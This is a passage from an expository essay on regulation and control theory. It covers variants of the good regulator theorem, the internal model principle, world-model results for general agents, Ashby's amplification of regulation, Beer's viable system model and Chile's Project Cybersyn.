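If the evidence leaves some doubt, Wentworth replaces low entropy with high *expected utility*, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If two pieces of evidence imply the same probabilities for the system's states, the same action is best for both. The simplest optimal regulator therefore behaves as if it had calculated those probabilities and then discarded the evidence.

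He was unsure whether this result also held for entropy, because entropy links decisions that expected utility keeps separate. Suppose a ferry is always on time on clear mornings and always late on foggy ones. Its arrival is predictable once the weather is known, but if clear and foggy mornings are equally common, arrivals overall have an entropy of 1 bit. The best action in fog therefore depends on what the ferry does when it is clear.

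Harwood (2025) proved in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the result does hold. Suppose a regulator chooses at random between two actions when it receives a certain piece of evidence. The overall outcome probabilities are then a weighted average of those it would get by always choosing one action and those it would get by always choosing the other. If those two sets of probabilities differ, the mixture has more entropy than at least one of them, so always choosing the corresponding action is better. The same reasoning applies to a regulator that takes different actions on two pieces of evidence that imply the same probabilities. Harwood's proof also allows chance to affect the outcome and drops an assumption Conant and Ashby had made for convenience, that all optimal regulators produce the same outcome probabilities.

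Harwood is nevertheless more sceptical than Wentworth about what such theorems can show, stressing that they concern a regulator's behaviour and reveal nothing about its internal structure. A regulator that behaves as if it had calculated a probability might be looking up its action in a list. In the earlier article, Harwood describes the original theorem as a neat result about random variables and entropy, but does not find it useful to think of it as a result about models. Wentworth agrees about the original theorem but thinks that extra conditions can force a regulator to contain something that deserves to be called a model.

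### Wentworth's repaired theorem

Wentworth's main theorem adds a delay between gathering evidence and making a decision. The regulator receives some evidence, keeps a summary of it, and later learns which decision it has to make. It must then act on the summary and the new information alone.

Suppose the reservoir has a day keeper, who reads the gauges, and a night keeper, who can't see them. The day keeper leaves a note for the night keeper, who will have to decide either whether to close a riverside road or whether to move patients out of a hospital. The day keeper doesn't know which decision it will be when writing the note.

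Closing the road causes a loss of 5 units, and a flood on an open road causes a loss of 100, so closing it is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 5%. For moving the patients, the threshold is 50%, because moving them causes a loss of 50 units and leaving them in a flood causes a loss of 100.

| Gauge readings | Chance of a flood | Close the road? | Move the patients? | Shortest useful note |
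|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little rain, low tide | 2% | No | No | Green |
| Heavy rain, low tide | 20% | Yes | No | Amber |
| Little rain, high tide | 20% | Yes | No | Amber |
| Heavy rain, high tide | 70% | Yes | Yes | Red |

The theorem has four conditions:

1. The regulator's decisions must be optimal, in the sense of having the highest expected utility.
2. Some information arrives early, and the regulator has to store it until the rest arrives.
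3. Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
4. The later information can pose many different problems. Whenever two pieces of early evidence imply different probabilities for the system's states, at least one of the possible problems must have a different best answer under each.

From these conditions, Wentworth shows that the summary must match the probabilities one to one, with exactly one version of the note for each possible probability. The two readings with a 20% chance of a flood lead to the same best answer to every question, so distinguishing them would waste space, and the third condition requires them to share a note. The readings with chances of 2% and 20% lead to different answers about the road, and those with 20% and 70% lead to different answers about the patients. If any of these shared a note, the night keeper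 would sometimes make the wrong decision, which the first condition rules out.

The note is a more substantial model than a golfer's fixed angle because it contains everything in the gauge readings that bears on the flood, and nothing else. But it is not a working replica of the river. The word "amber" means nothing to someone who doesn't know how the night keeper uses it, and an outsider who watched the keeper's decisions could infer only that it stood for a chance between 5% and 50%.

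The fourth condition is the most demanding. If only the road were at stake, two notes would be enough, and the summary would no longer distinguish a 20% chance of a flood from a 70% one. If the chance could be any whole percentage from 0 to 100, the note would have to record the exact figure only if the night keeper faced up to 100 different yes-or-no decisions, with a threshold between each neighbouring pair of percentages. A flood is a single yes-or-no feature, whereas a system with ten such features has 1,024 possible states, and specifying their probabilities takes 1,023 numbers.

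Requiring perfect decisions is also a strong condition. If the day keeper wrote "amber" on green nights too, the night keeper would sometimes close the road unnecessarily, losing 5 units instead of an expected 2. A regulator that could tolerate this extra loss of 3 units would need only two notes.

The storage condition matters less. If the day keeper copied out all the gauge readings, the night keeper could still work out the chance of a flood and make equally good decisions. The storage condition removes surplus information, while the other conditions ensure that the note contains what is necessary. The delay is essential, because the night keeper would not need a note if he or she could read the gauges directly.

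*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that results of this kind follow almost immediately from the known fact that the probabilities of the states summarize the evidence as compactly as possible without losing anything relevant. In a comment under the article, Wentworth, apparently, fully accepts this about the original theorem and partly about "my own version". The repaired theorem is no less useful for being easy to prove, because its value is in identifying conditions under which a regulator needs a summary.

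### Must a public regulator understand the system first?

People sometimes argue that governments should not regulate a technology until they understand it. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) attributes this view of AI to Silicon Valley libertarians, who want to wait until "the fog lifts", and compares waiting to letting pollution run its course. O'Reilly's *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (2023) starts from a similar premise but concludes that regulation should begin by requiring companies to disclose information.

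The good-regulator theorem does not justify waiting for a model of a system before regulating it. The theorem describes a regulator that is already optimal and does not cover how it became optimal or what knowledge it needed at the start. Conant and Ashby say that a model may develop as the regulator improves. A public regulator can also be useful without being optimal, in which case the theorem does not apply to it.

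The theorem also does not require a detailed understanding. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), which is about language models that judge the work of other AI systems, interprets Conant and Ashby's "model" as a way of sorting situations so that any two needing different responses are kept apart. On this interpretation, keeper A only needs to recognise a drought. According to The Regulatory Review, the authorities in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour, and neglected the much greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. To prevent explosions, they needed to tell a safe pressure from a dangerous one. They did not need a complete theory of steam engines, and knowing more about breathing would not have helped.

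A commenter on Harwood's article applies the theorem to the European Union as a regulator of AI, arguing that the EU is more likely than not to fail because it cannot observe the state of AI development well enough to meet the assumption of perfect knowledge. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow, because the theorem does not cover regulators that cannot observe the state. The law of requisite variety supports the concern better, because it also applies to regulators with incomplete information.

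*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) adds that the theorem applies only to a supervisor that senses, decides and can affect what happens next, so it does not cover an auditor who reviews an AI agent's records after the event. Even for an active supervisor, the theorem does not determine what the model should contain for legal purposes.

If no single response works in every state, a regulator needs some way to distinguish the states that call for different responses. This is a good reason to make a narrower demand on public regulators and require disclosure of the facts that would change what they do. Wentworth's theorem supports a broader requirement when a regulator does not yet know which decisions it will face and will not be able to collect the evidence later.

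## When a regulator needs a model

Whether a regulator needs a model depends on what counts as one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term "world model" as still surprisingly ambiguous, since people use it for learned simulators, video generators and predictors of a system's next state. Several results are more exact than Conant and Ashby's because each defines "model" and states what the regulator must achieve. These results differ greatly in how much knowledge they require the regulator to have.

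### The internal model principle

Proportional feedback never quite removes the effect of a constant disturbance. The thermostat with a gain of 9 still left the water bath 1 degree too cold after a 10-degree disturbance, because the heater supplies extra heat only while the bath is too cold.

A controller that sums past errors, a method called *integral control*, can remove the error completely. Suppose that each minute the controller adds enough heat to correct half the current error and keeps all the heat it has already added. The error falls from 10 degrees to 5, then to 2.5, and after ten minutes it is about a hundredth of a degree. If the heater is a third stronger than its label, the error still goes to zero, but faster.

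Once the error is zero, the controller receives no signal, but it must keep supplying 10 degrees of warming. It can do this because the sum of past errors stays the same until a new error changes it. A constant disturbance also stays the same, so the controller and the disturbance follow the same rule. In this sense, the controller contains a model of the disturbance.

Wonham and Francis (1976), in *The internal model principle of control theory*, proved a general version for linear systems. A controller that must cancel a class of disturbances perfectly, even if certain features of the system change slightly, has to use feedback from the regulated variable and contain a generator of that class of disturbances in its feedback path. Wonham (2018) divides the principle into two assertions: perfect regulation by error feedback requires an internal model, and perfect regulation that survives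 small changes in the system requires both error feedback and an internal model.

Different disturbances need different generators.

| Disturbance | Rule it follows | What the controller must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The next value equals this one | A sum of past errors |
| Steady rise | Each change equals the last change | A sum of past errors, and a sum of that sum |
| Alternation between hot and cold | The next value is the opposite of this one | A stored correction that reverses at each step |
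| Daily cycle | A smooth wave repeats every 24 hours | An oscillator with a 24-hour period |

A controller whose generator doesn't match the disturbance leaves a lasting error. For example, if the disturbance grows by 1 degree a minute, the simple integral controller stays 2 degrees behind, because it adds a degree of warming each minute only when the error is 2 degrees.

The principle requires the generator to model only the disturbance's pattern, not its size or cause, and not the water or the heater. An oscillator with a 24-hour period can cancel a large or small daily wave, whatever time it peaks, because feedback supplies the size and timing. The designer still needs some knowledge of the bath to keep the feedback stable.

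The proof applies only when regulation must be perfect. If the samples can tolerate water 1 degree too cold, the proportional thermostat works without a generator. The proof also assumes a linear system. Ruffini (2025) notes in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that extensions to nonlinear systems need further assumptions, and that no complete equivalent with the same guarantees is generally available.

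Noise is another difficulty for the internal model principle. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) examines a version that assumes the controller can run by itself once it has reached its steady behaviour. A controller that must keep reacting to noise to hold the system within a margin does not meet this assumption. If a coin toss sets the disturbance each minute, the controller has no generator to copy. The principle therefore requires a model only of disturbances that follow a rule, and it does not imply that a regulator must predict unpredictable ones.

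### Beliefs that an observer attributes

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo and colleagues require only that a good regulator and its environment, from at least one starting point, stay forever within a "good set" of acceptable combined states. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as its sensors supply information.

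An imaginary thermostat switches the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The room warms by 1 degree a minute when the heating is on and cools by 1 degree a minute when it is off. If the heating starts at 19°C, the temperature each minute is 19, 20, 21, 20, 19 and so on.

Whenever the thermostat is on, the room is at 19 or 20°C, so an observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is one of those two. "Off" can stand for the belief that it is 20 or 21°C. Someone who held the first belief would expect 20 or 21°C after a minute of heating. If the sensor then reads 21°C, the thermostat switches off, and the new belief is true. This belief is less precise than the sensor reading, but the definition allows a regulator to discard details.

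The general proof follows the same steps. An observer lists combinations of regulator and environment states that are all in the good set and lead only to combinations on the list. The belief attached to each regulator state is the set of environment states listed with it. A true belief is therefore always followed by another true belief.

The theorem assumes deterministic systems that change in steps, but it does not require the regulator to observe its whole environment. The theorem also covers organisms that regulate their own bodies, and even then the regulator's beliefs are about the environment.

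These beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, who eliminates suspects as clues come in. Both satisfy the theorem, so a designer cannot use it to determine whether a task needs a regulator whose attributed beliefs change. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should always begin by building a model. They also stress that the observer chooses the goal and the regulator's boundary, so two observers may attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat.

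### Shared information in two programs

To define a model without relying on an observer, Ruffini treats the world and the regulator as two computer programs that exchange signals. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A sequence of a million zeros has a low K, but a sequence of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a high one.

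A regulator succeeds, in this account, if it makes the world's output simpler. The measure of success, Δ, is the K of the output without the regulator minus the K of the output with it. The measure of the model is the information that the world W and the regulator R share,

M = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R),

which is the number of bits saved by describing the two programs together instead of separately.

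Ruffini assumes that shorter programs are more probable in advance, with each extra bit halving the probability. For any particular pair of world and regulator, the main theorem then limits the probability of that pair, given the observed output, to at most

C × 2ᴹ × 2^(−Δ),

where C is a constant. Ruffini concludes that a large Δ makes a regulator with little shared information exponentially unlikely.

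The conclusion does not follow. The derivation gives a tighter limit with an extra factor of 2^(−K(R)), which Ruffini drops to simplify the result. A regulator cannot share more information than it contains, so M is at most about K(R). Restoring the factor therefore makes the limit for every pair at most about C × 2^(−Δ), however much information the two programs share.

In one counterexample, a world prints a million random digits unless it receives a stop signal, in which case it prints zeros. A regulator that always sends the signal achieves a very large Δ, but its program is only a few bits long, so it can share only a few bits of information with the world. This pair of world and regulator is very improbable, but so is every other pair whose world could print those digits.

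Like Conant and Ashby's definition of success, Ruffini's also rewards a regulator that holds a water bath steadily at the wrong temperature.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Stronger conclusions are possible when an agent has to achieve many different goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a world model as estimates of the probability that each action, taken in each state, will lead to each possible next state. They prove that anyone who can set goals for a sufficiently capable agent can work out these probabilities from its choices.

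Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door 30% of the time. An examiner gives the robot a task with two ways to succeed. If it first moves left, the door must open on at most k of the next 100 pushes. If it first moves right, the door must open on more than k. The robot should go right when k is 10 and left when k is 50. As the examiner raises k, a competent robot switches from right to left at about 30, so the examiner can estimate the probability from the value of k at the switch. The examiner can repeat the test for every state, action and result.

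If P is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here n is the largest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ is its highest failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For P = 0.3 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 6.5 percentage points when n is 101 and 0.65 points when n is 10,001. If the agent's success rate can be as low as half the best possible rate, the maximum error for n = 101 rises only to 9.2 points.

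Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

A capable agent can still be ignorant of rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the limit on the error at n = 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. Rare events may be what matters to a regulator that must not fail even once. The theorem also requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot infer anything about the probabilities from the choices of an agent whose goals all concern the next step, even if the agent is perfect.

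The proof assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent observes it completely and can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. In an agent ecosystem, they change whenever an operator swaps in a new AI model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) had earlier proved that an agent that performs well after a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. A causal model requires more knowledge than a predictive one, because an agent can predict what follows each action without knowing which of two simultaneous variables affects the other.

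Several results from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state, provided that δ is below one half. The proof uses goals that refer to the hidden states. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, even an optimal agent need not model the underlying world. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average, and adds that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

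*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that does not know which of several environments it is in. If near-optimal behaviour in two environments leads through the same situation but requires incompatible actions there, the agent's memory must distinguish the two environments. If one action works well enough in both, it may not need to. Similarly, the law of requisite variety counts disturbances separately only when they require different responses.

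| Result | What is regulated | What the regulator observes | Kind of model implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonham and Francis | An error that must go to zero, even if the system changes slightly | The error | A generator of the disturbances |
| Virgo and colleagues | Combined states that must stay in a good set | Whatever its sensors detect | Beliefs attributed by an observer, possibly trivial |
| Ruffini | The complexity of the world's output | The world's output | Information shared by two programs, though the proof does not show it is necessary |
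| Richens and colleagues | Progress towards many multi-step goals | The whole state | Approximate probabilities of what each action leads to |
| Yamin and colleagues | Performance in several unlabelled environments | The current state and its own history | A memory that separates environments needing incompatible actions |

### Modelling the levers

Public regulators usually have a few fixed goals, such as keeping a payment system solvent, so the theorem of Richens and colleagues does not require them to predict everything that could happen in the system. They may only need to know how the things they can change affect the essential variables.

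In control engineering, regulation can take very little knowledge of the system. *Analysis and Synthesis of Low-Gain Integral Controllers for Nonlinear Systems* (Simpson-Porco, 2020) discusses systems that are already stable but too complex to model accurately. If such a system is linear and has one lever, using a slow enough integral controller requires knowing only whether more of the lever eventually raises or lowers the variable.

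The reason is that a slow controller lets the system settle between adjustments. The error is then

e = G × u + w,

where u is the lever's setting, w is the effect of the disturbance and G is the eventual effect of one unit of the lever. If the controller keeps changing u in proportion to −e, the error changes in proportion to −G × e. It shrinks whenever G is positive, whether G is 0.1 or 100, although a larger G requires a slower controller. If G is negative, the engineer reverses the direction of the adjustments.

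Power grids use this method. Their frequency falls when customers draw more power than generators supply, and rises when they draw less. Simpson-Porco describes how automatic generation control uses integral feedback to rebalance the two. Engineers set its gain very low, so that it acts slowly and does not destabilise a grid whose dynamics they know only roughly. The controller does not need to predict demand or find out why a power station has failed, as long as more generation raises the frequency and there is enough spare capacity. Not knowing the mechanism does little harm here only because the grid is already stable, since a controller this slow could not stop an error that doubled every ten minutes.

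Research on AI planning also supports concentrating a regulator's model on the levers it can use. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent that can plan well with its available actions must have an accurate model of what those actions do. The proof does not require the agent to model anything else.

They also tested planners in a simulation where a robot arm had to move three blocks close together. A planner that considered every action and used a language model to predict the results found no rewarding plan within its limit of four simulated searches. When the language model first narrowed the choice to actions it judged possible, the planner needed 2.75 searches on average. These averages come from only four runs. In another test, mistakes about which actions were possible led to catastrophic failures even though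 the planner had a perfect simulator of everything else.

Not knowing how a lever works is most dangerous when its effect can reverse. *A note on the control of processes exhibiting input multiplicity* (2022) gives the basic rule that integral control is stable only if the sign of the lever's effect does not change.

In a hypothetical furnace, more air makes the fire hotter up to a point, after which the excess air cools it. The fire reaches its maximum of 1,000°C at an air setting of 100, and burns at 900°C at a setting of either 80 or 120. The target is 900°C, and an integral controller adds air whenever the furnace is too cold. The controller works well at a setting of 80.

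Then a load of damp fuel lowers every temperature by 150 degrees. The furnace can no longer get above 850°C, so the controller keeps adding air. If the setting has passed 120 by the time dry fuel returns, the furnace is still below 900°C and every further increase makes it colder. The controller will blow out the fire even though the fuel is no longer damp. To prevent this, the designer would have needed only a rule never to raise the setting above 100, not a full theory of combustion.

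Several regulators can also make one another's errors worse, even when each has the correct sign for its own lever's effect. Suppose two rooms have badly connected heating pipes, so that turning up either room's heater by one unit warms that room by 1 degree and the other room by 2. Room A is 1 degree too cold and room B is 1 degree too warm, so A's controller turns its heater up by one unit and B's turns its heater down by one. Room A gains 1 degree from its own heater but loses 2 from B's, so it gets colder, while B gets warmer. Either controller would work if the other heater stayed at a fixed setting. *A Lyapunov Characterization of Robust D-Stability with Application to Decentralized Integral Control* (2026) analyses groups of local controllers using a table of every lever's steady effect on every error. This table is a model of the levers, and it can be far smaller than a model of the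 system.

AI agents make the effects of a regulator's levers harder to model because they can respond to its rules. For example, if an exchange announces that it will suspend trading after a 20% fall, agents that hold the asset might hurry to sell when the price is down 19%, so the rule could make a 20% fall more likely.

A regulator could look for such reversals by making small, reversible changes to a rule and measuring the combined response, without forecasting what any individual agent will do. It would have to repeat these trials as operators updated their agents. Small trials might also miss a reversal that happens only under stress, like the one in the furnace.

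## How a small regulator can control a much larger system

A regulator may know exactly what each of its possible actions does and still lack the capacity to carry them all out. Even with perfect intelligence, the general in Ashby's exercise could dictate only 3.6% of the orders needed. The last two chapters of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* are about regulators in this position, such as an ecologist trying to control an infection across a large region or an economist trying to prevent a slump.

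Ashby argues that large systems are usually hard to regulate because of the variety of their disturbances, and that people blame size because it is easy to see. Large systems tend to face more varied disturbances, since each extra part may start in an unknown state and let in influences from outside. But a large system with little variety, such as a warehouse holding a million identical bricks, needs hardly any regulation.

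If a regulator's capacity is fixed and the disturbances have more variety than it can handle, reorganising the regulator internally will not overcome the limit. It can only choose where to use its capacity. For example, an ecologist might concentrate on viruses and neglect bacteria, and a psychotherapist might treat some symptoms and leave others alone.

### Lower standards, more capacity or a constraint

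Ashby lists several ways a small regulator can control a much larger system. The simplest is to lower standards, which he calls somewhat trivial, though it can be very effective. In the invented water-bath table, widening the acceptable range from 36–37°C to 35–38°C removed the need for a thermostat. This helps only if the samples can survive at 35°C.

Another way is to add capacity. By Ashby's figures, matching the enemy's full variety would take 28 well-informed people dictating orders for 12 hours a day.

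The method that interests Ashby most is finding a constraint, or regularity, in the disturbances. Suppose the general discovers that the ten enemy divisions always manoeuvre in unison. The army is the same size, but its variety is now 1 million bits a day instead of 10 million, and the general's orders can match 36% of it. Ashby calls a constraint "the would-be regulator's only hope" when nobody can raise the regulator's capacity and the other methods fail.

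He looks closely at one constraint, that most disturbances repeat. A lifeboat goes out again and again, and a cough removes one particle of dust after another. Suppose a water bath is disturbed 400 times a year, each time by a draught, sunshine or a cold object, in any order. There are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of disturbances in a year, a variety of about 634 bits, and the year's correct responses must have the same variety.

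But the right response to a draught is the same in December as in March. Someone who decides in advance which of three responses to give to each of the three disturbances chooses one of 3³ = 27 possible rules, which takes less than 5 bits. A machine that follows the chosen rule can handle any of the 3⁴⁰⁰ possible years.

### Building a machine to do the regulating

*Amplification of regulation* is the use of a small regulator to build or select a larger one. Ashby calculates the gain for a thermostat that controls a water bath. The bath needs correcting 100 times a day, and each correction takes one bit of selection because it is a choice between raising and lowering the temperature. If the owner uses 1,000 bits of selection to choose and assemble the right thermostat, the thermostat then supplies 36,500 bits over a year, a gain of about 36.

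The gain depends on how long the machine runs. This thermostat breaks even after ten days and reaches a gain of 73 after two years, but it would be a waste of effort for a week-long experiment. A figure in *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2019) allows a similar calculation. Matching ten responses correctly to ten conditions means choosing one arrangement out of 3,628,800, which takes 21.8 bits. Choosing one response out of ten takes only 3.3 bits, so working out the rule once takes fewer bits than choosing separately seven times.

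An owner can do even better by buying a machine that somebody else has designed. In another of Ashby's examples, the mains voltage fluctuates hundreds of times a second, far too fast for a person to correct. The owner picks a voltage stabiliser from a catalogue that also lists a television set and a frequency changer. Choosing one of these three items is a selection of 1.58 bits, and the stabiliser then stops the fluctuations.

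This looks like cheating, and Ashby admits that the buyer obviously depends on the manufacturer. He compares it with a crane. The driver lifts a locomotive by moving a lever, but all the energy for the lifting comes from coal or oil. The crane's designer has to remember that no energy has been created, while the people on the quay care about getting the ship loaded.

The thermostat likewise draws on sources other than its owner. Its designer and manufacturer supplied most of the knowledge built into it. The water supplies the rest of the information it needs, because each of the 36,500 corrections depends on a temperature reading that goes directly from the bath to the thermostat. The law of requisite variety therefore still holds, and the thermostat has the capacity it needs to make 100 corrections a day. The owner's capacity has not grown, but the owner now uses it only to choose the thermostat.

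In Ashby's third example, which is closer to an organisation, twenty people have to keep the temperature and humidity constant in 2,000 rooms. He gives no rates, but suppose each room needs adjusting every ten minutes. The twenty would have to make 12,000 adjustments an hour, or one every six seconds each. If each room has an air conditioner, they can work as mechanics instead. If each air conditioner breaks down once a year on average, each mechanic has about two repairs a week. Ashby adds that a doctor who keeps the mechanics healthy could claim to be a third level of regulation.

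Animals that learn use the same method. Genes could not hold instructions for every situation an animal will meet, but they can build a brain that takes much of its information from the world. Ashby wonders whether people could go further and build a regulator with much more than human capacity to deal with society's ills. AI systems might one day fill that role.

Amplification also multiplies mistakes. If the owner wires the thermostat backwards, it will correct the temperature in the wrong direction, just as often and as reliably. Somebody has to notice the mistake, which takes some of the capacity the thermostat was meant to save.

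### Why the parts must be nearly independent

The maker of a large regulator must find a design that works among all those that don't. Ashby imagines a machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible values, where only one combination of values is right. There are 25⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10⁷⁰.

He compares this with looking for one particular atom in the visible universe, which he estimates contains about 10⁷³ atoms. An electronic tester that checked a million atoms a second would need more than 10⁵⁷ centuries. But a searcher who could ask which half of the remaining atoms contained the target would need only about 243 questions, or just over four minutes at one question a second.

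If each input to a machine affects only its own part and the parts can be tested separately, the maker can rule out many combinations with each test. The maker tries up to 25 values on the first part, keeps the one that works and moves on to the second. For 50 parts, that takes at most 50 × 25 = 1,250 tests, or about 21 minutes at one a second. If every input affected every part, the right value for the first input would look wrong until the other 49 were also right, and the maker would again have to search 10⁷⁰ combinations.

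Ashby calls a system *reducible* if it separates into parts that do not affect one another. People take this for granted, he says, so he imagines a world without it, where turning a page of a book might change the lights, move the table and alter the speed of the clock. Regulation and life would be impossible in such a world. The real world is mostly made of loosely connected parts. In a herd of cattle, for example, one cow's legs affect one another far more than they affect the next cow.

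Loosely connected parts can still fail together. The twenty mechanics can keep up because repairing one air conditioner does not upset the others, and because the breakdowns are spread over the year. Suppose all 2,000 machines contain the same faulty part, which fails on the same hot day. The average is still one breakdown a year for each machine, but each mechanic now has 100 to repair at once. At four repairs a day, the last room will be without cooling for five weeks. Every room needs the same repair, so the disturbance has very little variety. The mechanics know what to do but cannot do it in enough places at once.

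### How much can a dictator control?

Ashby claims that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to one man-power. This is hard to reconcile with his account of amplification three chapters later. If twenty mechanics can regulate 2,000 rooms, a dictator should be able to regulate more than one person's share of a country.

A general dictating for 12 hours a day can issue 360,000 bits of orders. Suppose a dictator appoints 100 officials, choosing each from 1,000 candidates. Each choice takes about 10 bits, so all 100 take about 1,000 bits. If each official then issues orders at the general's rate, the officials together produce 36 million bits a day.

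Hardly any of those bits come from the dictator. The officials respond to local reports that the dictator never sees, just as an air conditioner responds to a room that the mechanic has not entered. Ashby's figure is therefore a reasonable limit on what one person can decide, but far too low for what a regime can do in that person's name. The answer for the crane likewise depended on whether one asked about the driver's muscles or the load.

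Officials, unlike air conditioners, have aims of their own. A dictator who did nothing but read orders, as fast as the general dictates them, could check 1% of what the 100 officials issued. For the rest, the dictator would have to rely on the officials' loyalty, their fear of a spot check, or some sign of failure that reached the top. All of these leave room for officials to pursue their own ends. If they did, the country would be tightly regulated but not under the dictator's control.

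Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe a narrower limit that delegation does not remove. In a hierarchy, decisions about what the whole organisation does together can be no more complex than the people at the top can handle. A dictator can leave bridge repairs to thousands of engineers, but that does not help with a decision about war if only the dictator may make it and it depends on more information than one person can take in.

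### Beer's viable system model

Stafford Beer, a British steel executive who founded management cybernetics, tried to turn these ideas into a design for organisations. A manager always has far less variety than the business. Beer used the term *attenuator* for anything that reduces the variety reaching the manager, such as a summary, a category or a report that lists only exceptions. An *amplifier* is anything that increases the effect of the manager's decisions on the business, such as a standing rule, a training course or a deputy with the authority to act.

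Stafford Beer based the five levels of his *viable system model* on the human nervous system. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) explains how the model was meant to apply to a state-owned company in Chile.

| Level | Role | In a Chilean state company |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Does the work and handles most problems itself | Individual plants |
| System 2 | Carries information between the plants and upwards | Reports of production figures |
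| System 3 | Runs daily operations as a whole | Director of operations |
| System 4 | Plans for the future and links daily operations to the top | A development department |
| System 5 | Sets the overall direction | The chief executive |

The plants are largely autonomous and absorb most of the variety. A problem is reported to a higher level only if the level below has not solved it within a set time. Beer thought the same five levels recur at every size, so a plant is a small viable system inside a company, which is inside an industry and a nation.

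Suppose 100 companies each have ten problems a day, and each level solves 90% of the problems that reach it. The companies pass 100 of their 1,000 problems to industry committees, the committees pass ten to the national agency, and the agency passes one to the minister at the top.

Passing problems up this way causes delay. If each of the three lower levels has a day to try, the minister learns of the hardest problem after three days. By then, a problem that doubles every day will be eight times as large. Beer knew that the time limits mattered, and according to Medina, he called setting them "designing freedom". Longer limits give local managers more independence but delay help.

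An attenuator is safe only if the differences it discards don't require different responses. Suppose a filter raises an alarm when any factory's output falls by more than 5%. If every factory's output falls by 4% in the same week, the filter raises no alarm, although a national fall of 4% may be serious. Someone must therefore also check the factories' combined output.

Beer believed that all stable organisations have these five levels. Medina notes, however, that the vast majority of Chile's state companies lacked System 4, and that Beer found it missing from most firms of the time. Many of those firms had survived for years. Perhaps they did the work of System 4 informally, but then it is hard to say what would count as lacking it. If they did not, an organisation can last a long time without it. The model is more useful as a checklist for designers than as a law about which organisations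 survive.

### Project Cybersyn

Beer got the chance to try his ideas on a national economy in Chile. Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president in November 1970 and began to nationalise the country's main industries. By the end of 1971, the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies, and it was struggling to run them. Some of the managers it sent in were able, but others were unqualified or corrupt. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer in a senior post at the state development agency, CORFO, had read Beer's books and wrote to him for advice. Beer arrived in November 1971.

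The project had four parts, which reached very different stages before it ended.

| Part | Purpose | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Telex network linking state companies to Santiago | In regular use |
| Cyberstride | Software to detect abnormal production figures and trends | Produced its first printout in March 1972 and processed real data |
| CHECO | Simulator of the Chilean economy | Remained experimental |
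| Opsroom | Meeting room with seven chairs and projected charts | Prototype finished in December 1972 but never in operation |

According to Medina, in *Project Cybersyn*, the team could use only one mainframe computer, and built its network from 400 telex machines that an earlier government had bought and left in storage. Engineers visited factories and chose about five important figures to monitor in each. Each company could send its data only once a day, although Beer's early reports described real-time control of the economy. By May 1973, the system included, to some degree, 26.7% of the nationalised companies, and these earned half of the sector's revenue.

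Cybersyn's most important test, which nobody had designed it for, came in October 1972, when truck owners began a national strike to bring the economy to a halt. Shopkeepers and professional associations joined them. Flores set up an emergency centre where officials used the telex network to find out which roads were open, where fuel and raw materials were short, and where trucks were available. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Gustavo Silva, then responsible for energy at CORFO, told Medina that it coordinated 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of 40,000 striking drivers.

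Two hundred trucks could not do the work of 40,000 drivers, however well anyone coordinated them. The government therefore also used Ashby's first method and lowered its standard for success to keeping essential goods moving. The messages helped it use its few trucks where they mattered most. The government survived the strike, although it brought three senior officers into the cabinet afterwards.

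Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive. This is plausible, but the evidence comes largely from people who built or used the system, and nobody can tell how the government would have managed with telephones alone. After the strike, CORFO staff also used data from the network to write a daily report on production and transport, which they delivered by hand to the presidential palace. The report's figures were several days old, whereas economic statistics had previously taken six months.

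None of this tested the viable system model, because the strike centre used people, telex machines and trucks, not automatic regulation by Cyberstride. The ordinary system did not follow Beer's plan either. A factory manager was supposed to be warned of a problem first and have time to solve it before anyone higher up found out. But Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, recalled that his office ran the day's figures through the computer and sent the results straight to CORFO without telling the managers. In this respect, Cybersyn was more centralised than its design, and local units did not absorb variety as Beer intended.

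Flores came to think that Cybersyn was useful but could not regulate Chile's main problems, which included inflation, a lack of foreign credit, hoarding and the threat of a coup. It measured production, but most of the disturbances came from elsewhere. On 11 September 1973, the armed forces overthrew the government. Officers tried and failed to understand the project, then dismantled the operations room.

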